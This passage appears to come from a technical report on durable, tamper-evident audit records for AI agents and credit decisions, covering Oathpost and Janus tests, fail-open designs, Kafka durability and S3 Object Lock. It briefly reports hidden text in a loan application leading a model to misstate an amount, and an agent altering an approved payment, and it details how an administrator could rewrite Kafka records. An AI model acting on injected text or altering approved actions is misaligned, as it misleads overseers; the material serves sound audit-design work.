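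A checker that never finds anything may be unable to detect losses, so Shaw repeated the database kill with asynchronous commit. The system lost 7 decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each of five runs, yet every chain still passed verification. The service had committed before answering in these runs too, so that order protects the record only if the commit includes the flush to disk.

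The zero in the main experiment should be read with some caution. Shaw points out that the 125,112 decisions are not independent trials, because the danger is concentrated in the few hundred milliseconds around each fault. Five repetitions of each fault is a more accurate count. The faults stopped programs but never cut the power, everything ran on one laptop, and Shaw built both the system and the checker. The control run shows that the checker can detect missing decisions, but not whether it would catch duplicates or invented ones. The experiment is still good evidence for the order of steps, since the failure appeared in every run without the flush and in none with it.

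### Recorded decisions that nobody carried out

The faults did produce the opposite mismatch. In 287 cases the client got no answer but the chain had a record, and in one case the client got an error despite the record. Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of the total, arrived more than two seconds after the request, by which time the standard client library would have timed out. If the operator had configured the library to refuse unrecorded calls, the chain would contain an approval for a call that never ran.

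So an entry shows an examiner that the system made a decision, but not that the decision took effect. In the loan case, the log might contain a refusal that never reached the applicant, who heard nothing and applied again the next day. To find out whether the refusal went out, the examiner needs the records of the system that sends the letters. No recorder can guarantee on its own that a logged decision was delivered, because a crash can always happen between committing the entry and delivering the answer.

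Shaw concludes from reading the code that if the database saved a record but its confirmation got lost, a client that retried would create a second record of the same call. Saving the request's identifier in the same database transaction as the record would prevent this. Shaw also suggests sending the client's deadline with the request, so the service can decline to record a decision that is already too late. Neither change was in the version Shaw tested.

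*Janus* (Arslan, 2026), a system for agents that handle money, goes further than Oathpost by holding back the action itself. On its stricter path, a proxy delays a payment until the proposal, the verdict and any human approval are on disk in a signed hash chain. Arslan killed the logging process 81,033 times over 72 hours and found no integrity violation. In another test, Arslan killed the main process and a copy of the log took over. One acknowledged write in 40 was missing, presumably because the copy had not yet received it, but the log still passed verification. Flushing a record to one disk therefore protects it only while the bank keeps using that disk or a fully up-to-date copy.

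Arslan also found that writing a record first is of little use if it isn't tied to one exact action. In an early version, a person could approve a payment of 100 and the agent could then change the amount to 1,000,000 before it went out, because the approval was tied to the attempt rather than the amount. Every record was well formed and came before the payment, and the log passed the system's own audit. Janus now ties each approval to the proposal the person saw.

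Even then, the proposal can be wrong. In a trial with fictitious loan applications, text hidden in one of them led the model to state the amount as 4,000 euros when the applicant wanted 40,000. Janus could check only the stated amount against its lending limit of 5,000 euros. When Arslan replaced the model's approval step with one that approved everything, Janus paid out the 4,000. It had saved a durable record before paying, but that record misstated the amount the applicant had requested.

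### The cost, and how grouping writes lowers it

Over five repetitions, Oathpost handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second (range 19.4 to 63.9) for one customer organisation while answering 99% of requests within half a second. The limit applies per customer because each customer has one chain, and every new entry needs the hash of the previous one. A bank would probably count as one customer, so all its models would share the limit. At a steady pace, 58.5 a second is about five million decisions a day, which is plenty for consumer loans but far too few for a large trading firm.

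The usual remedy is **group commit**. The software collects the records that arrive during one flush, then flushes them all together. Each caller gets its answer only after its own record has been flushed. If the machine crashes before the flush, the whole group may be lost, but nobody has received any of those decisions. Beshane's computer needed about 4 milliseconds per flush. If 20 records shared each flush, it could in principle store about 5,000 records a second instead of 242, and each would wait for at most two flushes, about 8 milliseconds.

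Janus groups its writes in this way. Arslan measured 83,765 events a second with 64 programs writing at once and 195,393 with 256. The virtual disk may have confirmed flushes it hadn't made, so the test shows the throughput grouping can reach but not that every record was safe. The figures also cover only the log. A complete decision took a median of about 5 milliseconds when Janus handled one at a time and 66 milliseconds when it handled 256, and most of the extra time went into reading the log back.

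Grouping would help Oathpost less, because the flush is a small part of its delay. Oathpost locks the end of the chain for about 13 milliseconds to add an entry, and the flush takes about 2.5 milliseconds of that. The rest goes into four exchanges with the database and, probably, preparing the record. When Shaw removed the wait for the flush, one chain accepted 96 entries a second instead of 77. Combining the four exchanges into one would probably help more. The exchanges also make Oathpost slower when its database is farther away. With an extra 50 milliseconds in each direction between the service and its database, Oathpost delivered about one decision a second.

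Committing the record before answering can slow a system a lot, though how much depends heavily on the design. Shaw cites a study by Xu in which the fully protected version of an agent system reached about one-seventh of the throughput of a version that carried on without records. For a lender, however, a few milliseconds per application hardly matter, so speed is a poor reason to answer before committing the record.

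### Refusing to act or marking a gap

When the recorder is down, **fail-closed** software does not act until it can write the record. **Fail-open** software acts anyway and, at best, leaves a marker to show that a record is missing.

For the loan, failing closed seems clearly right. An applicant can wait a few minutes, but a decision without a record may cause trouble for both sides for years. If the model carried on whenever the recorder broke, a bank could also refuse people off the record by breaking the recorder on purpose, and an examiner would have trouble telling this from a genuine fault.

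But when a system fails closed, a fault in the log also disrupts the business. During Shaw's database outages, Oathpost refused nearly every request. A lender can tolerate that for 20 seconds, but a system that screens card payments for fraud can't stop without causing harm, because it must either block every customer or let every payment through. Failing closed also lets anyone who can overload the log halt the firm. And it is hard to justify stopping an agent's work because a tool that only monitors the agent has failed.

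When Oathpost's client gets no answer and its operator has chosen to fail open, the client writes a marker to a file on its own machine, flushes the file and then runs the call. The marker is a compromise that contains less than a decision record but is stored somewhere less likely to be down. Shaw tested the fail-open and fail-closed modes with 17,810 calls while killing the database, the decision service or the cache. No fail-closed call ran without a recorded approval, and every fail-open call that ran left a decision record or a marker. About 65 calls left both because the service was slow and recorded its decision after the client had given up, so adding the two kinds of record together counts these calls twice. Shaw did not test whether the markers survive a crash of the client's machine.

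A marker shows an examiner that a call went ahead without a recorded decision, and roughly when. It doesn't contain the income or the probability behind a refusal, but it is much better than nothing, because the examiner can count the gaps and ask why there were 40 on one afternoon.

Operators may not know which mode they are running. Oathpost fails open by default, even for agents whose rules it is supposed to enforce. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes a governance system with the same default. An examiner should therefore ask to see the configuration, since the product's name doesn't show which mode is in use.

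Shaw gives several examples of other software that loses records without leaving a marker for each one. Open Policy Agent, a common program for checking rules, keeps its decision log in memory between uploads and drops the oldest entries when space runs out. NovaFabric, which records agents' runs, follows the rule that recording "must never stall or fail the agent", and it drops events when it can't reach its collector. The operators of a gateway for language models reported that their first background queue for audit records silently lost data in production. These designs are reasonable for an engineering log but bad for evidence, because records vanish when the system is overloaded or failing, which is when an examiner is most likely to need them.

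### The drafts on agent audit records

The same disagreement appears in a set of 2026 drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. All are individual proposals with no official standing.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) would require an agent to record every denial before acting on it. In a system that the AI Act classes as high-risk, the agent would also have to write a record before any action that moves money or changes something outside the system, and a second record with the result afterwards. Sharif argues that a log written after the action can't prove that the action had to pass any check first. If a crash prevents a record, the agent would have to log the gap when it resumes, but it may not be able to detect the gap if its newest entries have been lost.

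In *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records*, Munoz (2026) likewise wants the record to exist before the agent sends its request, and ties the record to the request's exact bytes. That would rule out the swapped amount that Arslan found. The IETF draft *An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts* (2026) requires the component that enforces a decision to fail closed whenever there is uncertainty.

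By contrast, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, call auditing "inherently post-hoc". In their design, an auditor can use the records to prove afterwards what happened, but using them to block actions is out of scope. Shaw also cites a draft in which Liu and Ni say that components that only observe should generally fail open.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. An auditor can examine records after the event even if the agent wrote them beforehand, and few people would want a passive monitor to stop an agent's work. The difficult cases are components that an operator calls observers even though their records are the only evidence of a decision. A bank could label its loan recorder "observability" and let it fail open, and it might be following good practice under a rule like Liu and Ni's.

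### Decisions that never reach the recorder

Commit before answer protects only the decisions that pass through the recorder. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B, 2026) states the same limit: "An admission point governs what asks." If an old overnight job calls the bank's credit model directly, or an employee runs a copy of the model in a spreadsheet, there is no record, receipt or gap marker. Shaw assumes that every call goes through Oathpost and doesn't test that assumption.

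A record of a refusal can mislead for the same reason. Bradley B distinguishes systems where the component that decides also controls the action from "advisory" ones, where another component may act regardless of the decision. Janus has both kinds of path. On the stricter path, the proxy holds the payment. On the other, the agent's software makes the payment after asking for permission, and Janus would not stop it if it ignored a refusal. The log would then show a refused payment, and only the payment system's records would show that the money had left.

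Bradley B's remedy is to make the action depend on something created only when the decision is made. The bank's recorder could issue a random code with each record, and the letter-printing system could refuse to print a refusal without one. A valid code would then show, without relying on a clock, that the letter came after the decision. Each code must work only once, or one recorded refusal could cover any number of letters. It must also expire, or the bank could use an old decision to justify a new letter. The bank would have to send every refusal through that printing system, because a clerk can turn an applicant down by phone without a code.

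## The streaming platform as an append-only log

Decision records are usually needed outside the database where the recorder writes them. A streaming platform such as Apache Kafka delivers copies to fraud staff, the team that monitors the model's performance and the long-term archive. Because Kafka adds records only at the end of its logs, some vendors present it as an audit trail in its own right. Whether it can serve as one depends on how it stores records and who can delete or replace them.

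### How Kafka stores a record

A Kafka **topic** is a named stream of records, such as "credit-decisions". It consists of one or more **partitions**, each a separate log. When the recorder sends the refusal, Kafka adds it to the end of one partition and gives it an **offset**, its position in that partition counted from zero. Suppose the refusal is stored in partition 4 at offset 88,213. On disk, a partition is a directory of **segment files**. Kafka writes to the newest segment and starts another when that one reaches a set size or age.

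Kafka's servers are called brokers, the programs that write to it are called producers, and the programs that read from it are called consumers. According to Apache Kafka's *Design* documentation, a consumer's position in a partition is a single number, the offset of the next record it will read. Reading a record doesn't remove it, so ten systems can read the same refusal, and any of them can reread it.

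Kafka keeps copies of each partition, called **replicas**, on several brokers. One replica, the leader, receives all the writes, and the others, called followers, copy from it. The in-sync replicas are the leader and the followers that have kept up with it. A record is committed once every in-sync replica has it, and consumers can't see it before then. With three in-sync replicas, a committed record survives the failure of any two.

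### What the producer settings promise

The `acks` setting controls how long the producer waits for an acknowledgement. With `acks=0`, it doesn't wait. With `acks=1`, it waits until the leader has the record. With `acks=all`, the default in current versions, it waits until every in-sync replica has the record, which takes around 10 milliseconds.

With `acks=all`, Kafka waits only for the replicas that are in sync at that moment. If a topic has two replicas and one fails, Kafka still acknowledges writes, but only one copy exists, and the record is lost if that broker fails too. Setting `min.insync.replicas` to two on a topic with three replicas prevents this, because Kafka then rejects `acks=all` writes when only one in-sync replica is left. A recorder that waits for the acknowledgement would then fail closed.

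Idempotence prevents duplicates when an acknowledgement is lost. If the network fails just after the recorder sends the refusal, the recorder may receive no acknowledgement even though Kafka stored the message, and sending it again could create a duplicate. With `enable.idempotence=true`, also a default, Kafka gives each producer an ID and the producer numbers its messages, so the broker can discard a message it already has. This works only while the same producer keeps running. If the recorder crashes and its replacement sends the refusal again, Kafka treats it as a new message. Each decision record therefore needs its own identifier, so an examiner can recognise two copies of one refusal.

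### Keys and sequence numbers

Kafka preserves order only within a partition. If the application arrives in partition 2 and the refusal in partition 4, their offsets don't show which came first. Kafka normally chooses a record's partition by hashing its key, so if the bank uses the application number as the key, the application, the score, the refusal and the record that the letter was sent all land in one partition, in the order the producer sent them. The bank should also choose the number of partitions at the start and keep it. Adding partitions can change which partition a key maps to, so a later record about the same loan could land in a different one.

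Offsets number records in order, but they can have gaps even when nothing is wrong. Kafka uses some offsets for its own markers, which consumers never see. An examiner who finds offset 88,212 followed by 88,214 can't tell whether a decision is missing.

The recorder should therefore write its own number into each record, with a separate unbroken series for each partition. A jump from 5,210 to 5,212 in partition 4 then means that a record is missing. A single series for the whole topic would force all copies of the recorder to share one counter, and nobody could check a partition alone, since a partition with the numbers 1, 4 and 9 could be complete. Only one copy of the recorder should write to each partition, or the copies would mix up their numbers. As with the loan log in the database, checking the numbers won't detect records lost from the end of the series, and somebody who rewrites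 the whole log can renumber it.

### Does an append-only design prevent tampering?

Confluent sells a managed version of Kafka. Confluent's *How to Build Real-Time Compliance & Audit Logging With Apache Kafka* describes the append-only log as "a natural safeguard against data tampering". There is some truth in this. Kafka has no command for changing a stored record, so a program that can only write to the topic cannot turn 31,000 into 13,000 in place. That helps against a faulty or hijacked application. But records can still disappear from Kafka in several ordinary ways, and whoever runs the cluster can replace them:

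- By default, Kafka deletes records after seven days. It deletes whole segments, so a record stays until the newest record in its segment is old enough.
- A topic can have a size limit for each partition. Kafka then deletes the oldest segments when the partition grows too large, so a busy week shortens the history.
- Compaction, an optional way of saving space, deletes older records that have the same key as a newer one.
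- The delete-records command removes everything in a partition before a chosen offset.
- Deleting the topic removes all its partitions.
- An administrator can change a setting, for instance by cutting the retention period to one minute, waiting for Kafka to delete the old segments and then restoring the seven days.
- Anyone who can log in to the brokers' machines can delete or edit the segment files directly.

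Under the defaults, the refusal would be gone about two years before the examiner asked for it, and long before Regulation B lets the bank discard it. Even if a bank uses Kafka only to carry records to an archive, Kafka may delete decisions that the archive never received if the program feeding it stops for ten days and nobody notices. Jepsen, a consultancy that tests how databases and streaming platforms behave when parts of them fail, mentions in *Redpanda 21.10.1* that expiry can make consumers miss messages. Redpanda is a platform compatible with Kafka. Bugs in the deletion process can also lose data. In October 2026, Apache Kafka (2026) released version 4.3.2 to fix about 60 issues, including a potential loss of data in the size-based retention of tiered storage, which moves old segments to cheaper storage.

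Compaction is the most dangerous of these for an audit topic because it lets any program with write permission erase records. Kafka's developers built it for data such as a customer's current email address, where only the latest value matters. Suppose the bank uses the application number as the key and turns compaction on. If someone then sends a "correction" with the same key and an income of 13,000, Kafka will eventually delete the original record with 31,000. A record with a key and an empty body removes all earlier records with that key, and by default Kafka can delete this marker too after 24 hours. The other records keep their offsets, so a gap remains, but ordinary compaction also leaves many gaps, so a gap is not evidence of tampering.

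Kafka requires separate permissions for writing, deleting and changing settings, and the recorder needs only permission to write. The administrator, however, can grant any permission to anyone, including themselves. Kafka also has no defence against a dishonest broker. According to its design document, it does not handle "Byzantine" failures, in which a machine gives arbitrary or malicious responses "perhaps due to bugs or foul play".

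A Confluent guide recommends copying audit records from Kafka to write-once storage and, for a stronger guarantee, adding cryptographic hashes.

### Editing the file and copying the topic

Producers send records in batches, and each batch has a checksum, a 32-bit number that Kafka computes from the batch's contents with the public CRC-32C formula. The checksum lets Kafka detect damage from a bad disk or network connection. It doesn't protect against deliberate changes, because the formula uses no secret key and the checksum is stored in the same file as the data.

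Suppose someone with access to the disk opens the segment with the refused loan. The figures 31000 and 13000 both have five digits, so if the batch is uncompressed text, replacing one with the other changes no lengths or positions in the file. Only the checksum no longer matches. The person recalculates it for the altered batch and overwrites the old four bytes, and the batch then passes Kafka's check.

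The other replicas still contain 31,000 at this point. Kafka won't detect the difference, because followers fetch only new records from the leader and don't compare old ones, but an examiner who compared the files on all the brokers would. An editor with access to every broker can remove this evidence too by deleting the followers' copies. Kafka's recovery mechanism then copies the leader's partition, including the altered record, to every follower.

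An administrator can get the same result without touching a file:

1. Create a temporary topic with the same number of partitions.
2. Copy every record into the same partition and in the same order, with its original key and timestamp, but change the income at offset 88,213 to 13,000.
3. Delete the original topic and create a new, empty one with the same name.
4. Copy everything back from the temporary topic and delete it.

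Kafka numbers the records in the new topic from zero, so the altered refusal again has offset 88,213. The timestamps match because the producer supplies them by default. If the original topic had gaps or its oldest records had expired, the administrator would have to reproduce the original numbering with filler records, which takes some care but no special access. The recorder would have to pause during the copying, so planned overnight maintenance would be a good time to do it.

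Consumers would probably not detect the change. A system that has already read past offset 88,213 would not normally reread it, and its saved offsets still point to the right places. The bank's own sequence numbers also remain intact because the administrator copied them.

The copy leaves some traces. Kafka gives each topic a random internal ID, so the new topic's ID differs from the original's. The batches also carry the ID of the producer that copied them instead of the recorder's. These traces help only an examiner who noted the old IDs somewhere else. The consumers' data is better evidence. If the fraud team's database received the record on the day of the refusal, it still shows 31,000. An administrator alone may not be able to change that database, but the bank as a whole can.

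### Acknowledging before the flush

A record in Kafka can also disappear by accident. Kafka normally acknowledges a record before flushing it to disk. With `acks=all`, Kafka waits until all in-sync replicas have the record, but every copy may still be only in memory, where a power cut would erase it.

Kafka's developers give two reasons for not flushing every write to disk. The first is that doing so can slow the system by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Beshane measured a similar slowdown on a single machine. The second is that disk errors, which the developers report are the most common problem in practice, often destroy data that was already on the disk. A copy on another machine protects against that loss, which flushing cannot do.

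Vanlightly, an engineer at Confluent, explains why copies alone aren't enough and what Kafka adds to them. Suppose three brokers use Raft, a common method in which a majority of the machines elects the leader. The refusal has reached brokers 1 and 2, a majority, so the client has received its acknowledgement. Broker 1 then loses power before flushing the refusal to disk and restarts without it. Broker 3 never received the refusal, so brokers 1 and 3 can now elect broker 1 as leader, and broker 2 then has to delete the refusal to match the new leader's log. No broker has the record any longer, although only one lost power. Systems based on Raft therefore have to flush a record to disk before they acknowledge it.

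If broker 1 failed, Kafka would remove it from the in-sync replicas. After restarting, broker 1 would have to fetch the missing records from broker 2 before it could rejoin and become eligible to lead, so the refusal would survive. If the Kafka program crashes but the machine keeps running, even broker 1 loses no records.

This design doesn't protect against a power cut that stops every broker before it flushes, because no broker can then supply the missing records. Vanlightly recommends putting the brokers in separate data centres, which firms that need durability should do anyway. He also concedes that Kafka, then at version 3.5, could lose data if the only replica still in sync failed. The proposal KIP-966 addresses this case.

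Other systems show why the recovery rules matter. Jepsen's *NATS 2.12.1* (2025) describes a streaming platform that uses a form of Raft and by default flushed only once every two minutes. NATS could lose acknowledged messages after a single power failure combined with paused programs or a broken network connection, much as in Vanlightly's example. Jepsen (2026) reported that MariaDB Galera Cluster, a replicated database, could lose committed transactions when its machines crashed in quick succession, because its recommended settings also delayed the flush.

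Vanlightly's argument seems sound for ordinary failures, but it concerns a system spread over several sites, and a bank may run all its brokers in one building. Such a bank can set `flush.messages=1`, which makes each broker flush every record, with the slowdown described earlier. Alternatively, if the recorder flushes the refusal to its own database before sending the letter, the bank can keep that copy until the archive confirms the record, so that the decision survives if Kafka loses its copy.

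### Jepsen's tests in 2024

In November 2024 Jepsen published tests of Bufstream, a Kafka-compatible platform that keeps its data in cloud object storage instead of on the brokers' disks. Buf, which makes Bufstream, paid for the work. Jepsen also ran some of the tests on Kafka itself.

The test programs sent unique integers to many partitions and recorded the offset in each acknowledgement. Other programs read the partitions and recorded the number at each offset. Meanwhile, Jepsen froze and killed processes, cut network connections and shifted clocks, sometimes in only one part of the system. It then ended the faults, waited for recovery and read every partition again from offset 0. Jepsen counted a number as lost if the system had acknowledged it but the readers went past its offset without ever finding it. The clients generally used the safest settings, including `acks=all` and idempotence.

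Bufstream lost acknowledged records in two ways. Version 0.1.2 lost 240 records in a 100-second run with 6,761 write transactions, and it regularly lost records even without faults. The cause was a bug in a mechanism that Bufstream had added to make transactions safer. A test version of 0.1.3 lost 22 of 16,770 records in a five-minute run with brief faults, because of a filter meant to limit the size of responses. In tests of this version, some records were visible for about half a second before readers began skipping them.

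If a bank puts Kafka offsets in its receipts, another fault could have made some of them wrong. When Bufstream returned a certain error, it left out a field, and the official Java client treated the error as a successful write at offset 0. The record later appeared at a different offset, but its receipt would have pointed to the first record in the partition. All of these problems were fixed by version 0.1.3, and no customer had installed version 0.1.2.

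Jepsen also found a flaw in Kafka's own protocol for transactions, which Bufstream had copied. A Kafka transaction groups several records so that readers who ask only for committed data see either all of them or none. A bank might use one to write the refusal to the audit topic and, at the same time, the order for the letter to the printing system's topic. Jepsen traced one failure as follows:

1. A client finished a transaction and sent a commit message to one server. The message got delayed, so the client automatically sent another to a second server, which confirmed it.
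2. The client ran a second transaction and cancelled it, without any problem.
3. It began a third transaction and wrote one record.
4. The delayed commit message from the first transaction now arrived, and the server applied it to the transaction in progress, the third.
5. The client's remaining records became part of a new transaction, which the client then cancelled, as it had meant to do with the whole group.

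Readers saw only the one record, which should never have become visible. Jepsen calls this a torn transaction. It happened because a commit message did not identify its transaction, so the server committed whatever was open. The same flaw could cancel a transaction that the client believed it had committed. In the bank's case, the letter could go out while the record of the refusal vanished, even though the recorder had worked correctly. When Jepsen paused processes, it saw cancelled records become visible and transactions tear in Kafka itself.

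A program that copies records from one topic to another in transactions, as an archive feed might, may not reread the same records after a transaction fails. In a five-minute test without faults, the program moved on to later records in 17,048 cases and went back in 2,221. Kafka's engineers told Jepsen that this was intentional and that programs have to go back themselves, as Kafka's design document now states. An archive feed that doesn't go back can skip decisions without any error.

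Jepsen's method can show that a bug exists but not that there are none. In its 2022 tests of Redpanda, an earlier platform of this kind, Jepsen counted seven safety issues, including lost or stale messages that were still under investigation when it published.

### What Kafka 4.0 changed

Kafka 4.0 introduced a new transaction protocol, proposed in KIP-890. Each producer already had an epoch, a number that Kafka increased when the producer restarted so that servers could reject messages from the old copy. Under the new protocol, the epoch also increases every time a transaction ends, so the producer's ID and epoch together identify a single transaction.

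KIP-890 changes the epoch after every transaction. If the first transaction in Jepsen's example has epoch 7, the epoch becomes 8 when that transaction ends and 9 after the cancelled second transaction. The delayed commit message still has epoch 7, so the server rejects it and the third transaction stays whole. In the bug report, Apache Kafka's *A delayed EndTxn message can cause aborted read, lost writes, atomicity violation*, Kyle Kingsbury of Jepsen had suggested changing the epoch only when the result of a commit was unclear.

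The new protocol is on by default in Kafka 4.0 and later. According to Apache Kafka's *Transaction Protocol*, it works only if the feature flag `transaction.version` is 2 on the servers and the producers use version 4.0 or later. An administrator can lower the flag, so an examiner should ask for its current value as well as the Kafka version.

The first releases left a smaller gap. When a transaction ends, one server, the coordinator, sends a marker to every partition involved. Apache Kafka's *KIP-1228 Add Transaction Version to WriteTxnMarkersRequest* explains that partitions still accepted a marker whose epoch equalled the current one. A late duplicate of an old marker could therefore end the next transaction. KIP-1228 requires the marker's epoch to be higher than the current one. Olshan (2025), a Kafka engineer, indicated that this stricter check arrived in version 4.2, and servers without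 it still have the gap. The current version is 4.4.0, released on 22 October 2026 according to Apache Kafka's *Downloads*.

The new protocol also introduced a bug, which Olshan describes in *TV2 can allow for ongoing transactions with max epoch that never complete*. If a transaction timed out just as the epoch neared its maximum, the producer could start a transaction that could never finish. Consumers that read only committed data cannot read past such a transaction. Kafka's developers have since fixed the bug.

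Evidence that the protocol now works comes mostly from its developers, who planned unit and integration tests for it. Jepsen published no new test of Kafka between its 2024 report and late March 2026. Bischel reports in *Impossible to recover hanging transactions in Kafka 3.9 in KRaft mode* that transactions got stuck in version 3.9, but that he has not seen this in Kafka 4 with KIP-890. That is encouraging, but it is one developer's experience and concerns stuck transactions, not torn ones. The new epoch rule addresses the exact cause Jepsen found, so it probably prevents that failure. Repeating Jepsen's tests would show whether other failures remain.

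Older clients get only part of the protection. The server checks that a transaction is open before it accepts a record from them, which prevents some stuck transactions. A late record from an earlier transaction can still end up in the next one, because both transactions have the same epoch. Operators can also switch off the server's check to gain speed.

Kafka-compatible platforms have to implement the KIP-890 protocol themselves. Bufstream 0.1.3 added its own numbering to detect delayed messages, but the numbering could not correct for messages that reached Bufstream out of order, and Jepsen still saw lost writes and torn transactions. A bank on such a platform should ask the vendor whether it supports KIP-890 and whether anyone has tested that support under failure.

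An audit topic can avoid most of this risk by not using transactions. If the recorder puts the income, the model version, the probability, the cut-off and the refusal in one Kafka record, there is no group of records that could be only partly committed. The bank would still need a way to match refusals with letters, such as the one-time codes described earlier.

### Settings for an audit topic

These settings make accidental loss much less likely, and some restrict what an application can do. None of them stops the bank itself from altering a record, so the bank should also move closed segments or copies of the records to locked storage.

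| Setting or practice | What it secures | What it does not secure |
|---|---|---|
| Three replicas in separate data centres, with `min.insync.replicas=2` | With `acks=all`, at least two brokers have each acknowledged record | Alteration by an administrator; writes stop when only one replica is in sync |
| `acks=all` | The recorder learns that every in-sync replica has the record | A flush to disk; decisions that never reach the recorder |
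| `enable.idempotence=true` | No duplicates when a running producer resends a record | Duplicates after the recorder restarts |
| `unclean.leader.election.enable=false` | An outdated replica cannot take over and drop committed records | Availability, if all in-sync replicas fail |
| `flush.messages=1` | Records survive a power cut at every site | Speed; disks that confirm a flush they have not made |
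| `cleanup.policy=delete` | No compaction, so a new record cannot displace an old one | Deletion by age or size |
| `retention.ms=-1` and `retention.bytes=-1` | No automatic deletion by age or size | Later changes to these settings; delete-records; topic deletion |
| Write permission only for the recorder | A hijacked recorder cannot delete records or change settings | False new records; anything an administrator does |
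| Application number as key, with a fixed number of partitions | The order of events for one loan | The order of events across partitions |
| The bank's own sequence numbers for each partition | Missing records in the middle become visible | Losses at the end; a rewritten log with new numbers |
| `transaction.version=2`, with servers on 4.2 or later and producers on 4.0 or later | A delayed commit message cannot end a later transaction | Transactions from older clients; a consumer that skips records after a failed transaction |

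## Write-once storage and the duty to erase

The bank can copy its decision records from Kafka into write-once storage, which many firms rent from a cloud provider. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers it through Object Lock, a feature of its file storage service, Amazon S3. But European data-protection law sometimes requires a firm to delete personal data that it has locked.

### Versions, dates and holds

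S3 stores files, called objects, in containers called buckets. Object Lock works only in buckets that keep old versions. If the bank uploads a second file under the same name, S3 keeps the first file and adds the new one as the current version. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, each version has its own lock, which can be a retention period, a legal hold or both.

A retention period ends on a retain-until date, and S3 blocks deletion of the version until then. A legal hold lasts until someone with the right permission removes it. If the applicant sues the bank, a legal hold would keep the loan file locked even after its retention period ends.

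Some retention periods start with an event whose date isn't known in advance, such as the closing of an account. Banks used to guess a distant date or extend the lock every month or so. In September 2026, AWS added event holds to S3 for such cases (*Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds*, 2026). The bank sets a duration, say five years, and S3 protects the object version while the hold is on. When the bank releases the hold, S3 sets the retain-until date to five years from that day. An event hold suits the record of a granted loan that may run for 20 years. A refused loan doesn't need one, because the bank knows the start date when it sends the refusal letter.

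### Who can override the lock

Every retention period is in one of two modes. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can shorten the period or delete the version if the request includes a header to bypass the lock. S3's web console adds this header by default, so an administrator with the permission can delete a locked record there, even by mistake, as if it had no lock.

In compliance mode, no user can delete the version, shorten its retention period or change the mode. This applies even to the root user, who otherwise has full control of the account.

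Governance mode can stop a lone administrator if somebody else holds the special permission, but not the bank as a whole, which can grant that permission to anyone. In compliance mode, the bank relies on Amazon to enforce the lock, and Amazon has no obvious motive to help a bank change an applicant's recorded income. Compliance mode therefore gives a supervisor much stronger evidence, provided the bank used it properly.

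### The Cohasset assessments

Storage vendors often support their claims about SEC Rule 17a-4 with a report from Cohasset Associates, a US records management consultancy. AWS's *SEC Rules 17a-4 and 18a-6* cites Cohasset reports on several Amazon products and describes how these products can help customers comply "when properly configured".

Google engaged Cohasset Associates to write the *Google Cloud Storage Compliance Assessment* (2023). Cohasset relied on discussions, system documentation, user guides and related materials, and it lists no testing of its own. It also assessed another vendor's storage software, MinIO's, at MinIO's request.

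In Cohasset's opinion, Google's storage meets the write-once requirement in locked mode, Google's counterpart to compliance mode. Cohasset did not assess the less restrictive unlocked mode or the audit-trail alternative in Rule 17a-4. The opinion depends on the customer's settings. For example, a customer who locks individual records must give each one a locked mode and a retain-until time. Cohasset also encourages customers to place a "lien" on the project containing the bucket, so that nobody can delete the project without first removing the lien.

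Scality, which sells competing storage, reports in *S3 Compliance* that governance mode also passes the assessment usually cited for Object Lock, if the firm controls and monitors the administrators who can bypass the lock. On that reading, a broker-dealer could satisfy the write-once rule even though its own administrators can bypass the lock.

A Cohasset report therefore gives an examiner an opinion on what the product can do, but does not cover how this bank set it up. The examiner should ask for the loan record's mode and retain-until date, which AWS lets users look up for a single version or list for many objects at once.

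### From Kafka to locked storage

Kafka's tiered storage copies closed segments to cloud storage such as S3, where Kafka can keep them much longer than on the brokers' own disks, but it deletes these copies when the topic's retention period ends. According to Apache Kafka's release notes, deleting a topic also deletes its data from the remote storage.

Instaclustr, which runs Kafka for its customers, rules out locked storage in its documentation, *Using Kafka Tiered Storage*. An S3 bucket must have neither versioning nor Object Lock, and a Microsoft Azure container must not have version-level immutability. Confluent's own form of tiered storage needs permission to delete objects from the bucket. Confluent's list of known limitations does not mention Object Lock.

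If a bank tried the combination anyway, S3's rules suggest that an ordinary delete request, which doesn't specify a version, would hide the segment behind a "delete marker" and keep the locked data. S3 would report success, so Kafka would treat the segment as deleted, while the bank continued to pay to store it. The evidence might survive, but the bank would rely on behaviour that neither company documents for tiered storage. Unlimited retention would avoid the routine deletions, though Instaclustr's ban would still apply.

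A separate export is safer. A small program reads the topic like any other consumer, collects the records into files and uploads them to a bucket in compliance mode. It should save its position in the topic only after S3 confirms the upload, so a crash causes duplicates instead of gaps. If each file name includes the partition and the first and last offsets, a missing file is easy to notice. The program needs permission to write to the bucket but not to delete from it.

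In a guide for broker-dealers, AWS explains that firms commonly send records to the archive at the end of each business day, with hundreds or thousands of records in one file. It also describes firms checking the data and correcting any issues before they lock it. That order is risky for a decision record because somebody could change 31,000 to 13,000 during the corrections. The bank should lock the raw records first and store any corrected copy separately.

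### The alterable window

Until the lock takes effect, an administrator can alter the record in Kafka by editing files or copying the topic. If Kafka closes a segment every hour and the export takes up to five minutes to upload it, the first record in the segment waits longest for the lock, up to 65 minutes. At 30 decisions a second, up to 65 × 60 × 30 = 117,000 records can be waiting at the same time.

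That is the peak, just before an upload finishes. Immediately afterwards, only the last five minutes of records are unlocked, or 9,000. The export schedule makes a large difference:

| Export schedule | Longest wait | Unlocked records at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| One file a minute, five seconds to upload | 65 seconds | 1,950 |
| One file an hour, five minutes to upload | 65 minutes | 117,000 |
| One file a day, five minutes to upload | 24 hours and 5 minutes | 2,601,000 |

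Uploading every minute creates 1,440 files a day for each partition instead of 24, and AWS charges for each upload. For a bank that makes 30 decisions a second, the added charge still seems reasonable for a window of about a minute.

The window can be longer than scheduled. Kafka checks a segment's age only when a new record arrives, so if applications stop in the evening, the last segment may stay open until morning. If the export fails for ten days, the window grows to ten days. The bank therefore needs an alarm based on the age of the oldest unlocked record.

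In the loan case, even a daily export would have preserved the original figure, because the change came months later. A short window matters more if someone realises within minutes that a decision looks bad, or if the bank routinely alters records before it locks them. Sending checkpoints to an outside witness can shorten the window further without more uploads to S3.

S3 also gives each version a creation time, which makes backdating harder. If the record of a March refusal is in a version that S3 created in September, the bank has to explain the delay.

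### What a lock does not stop

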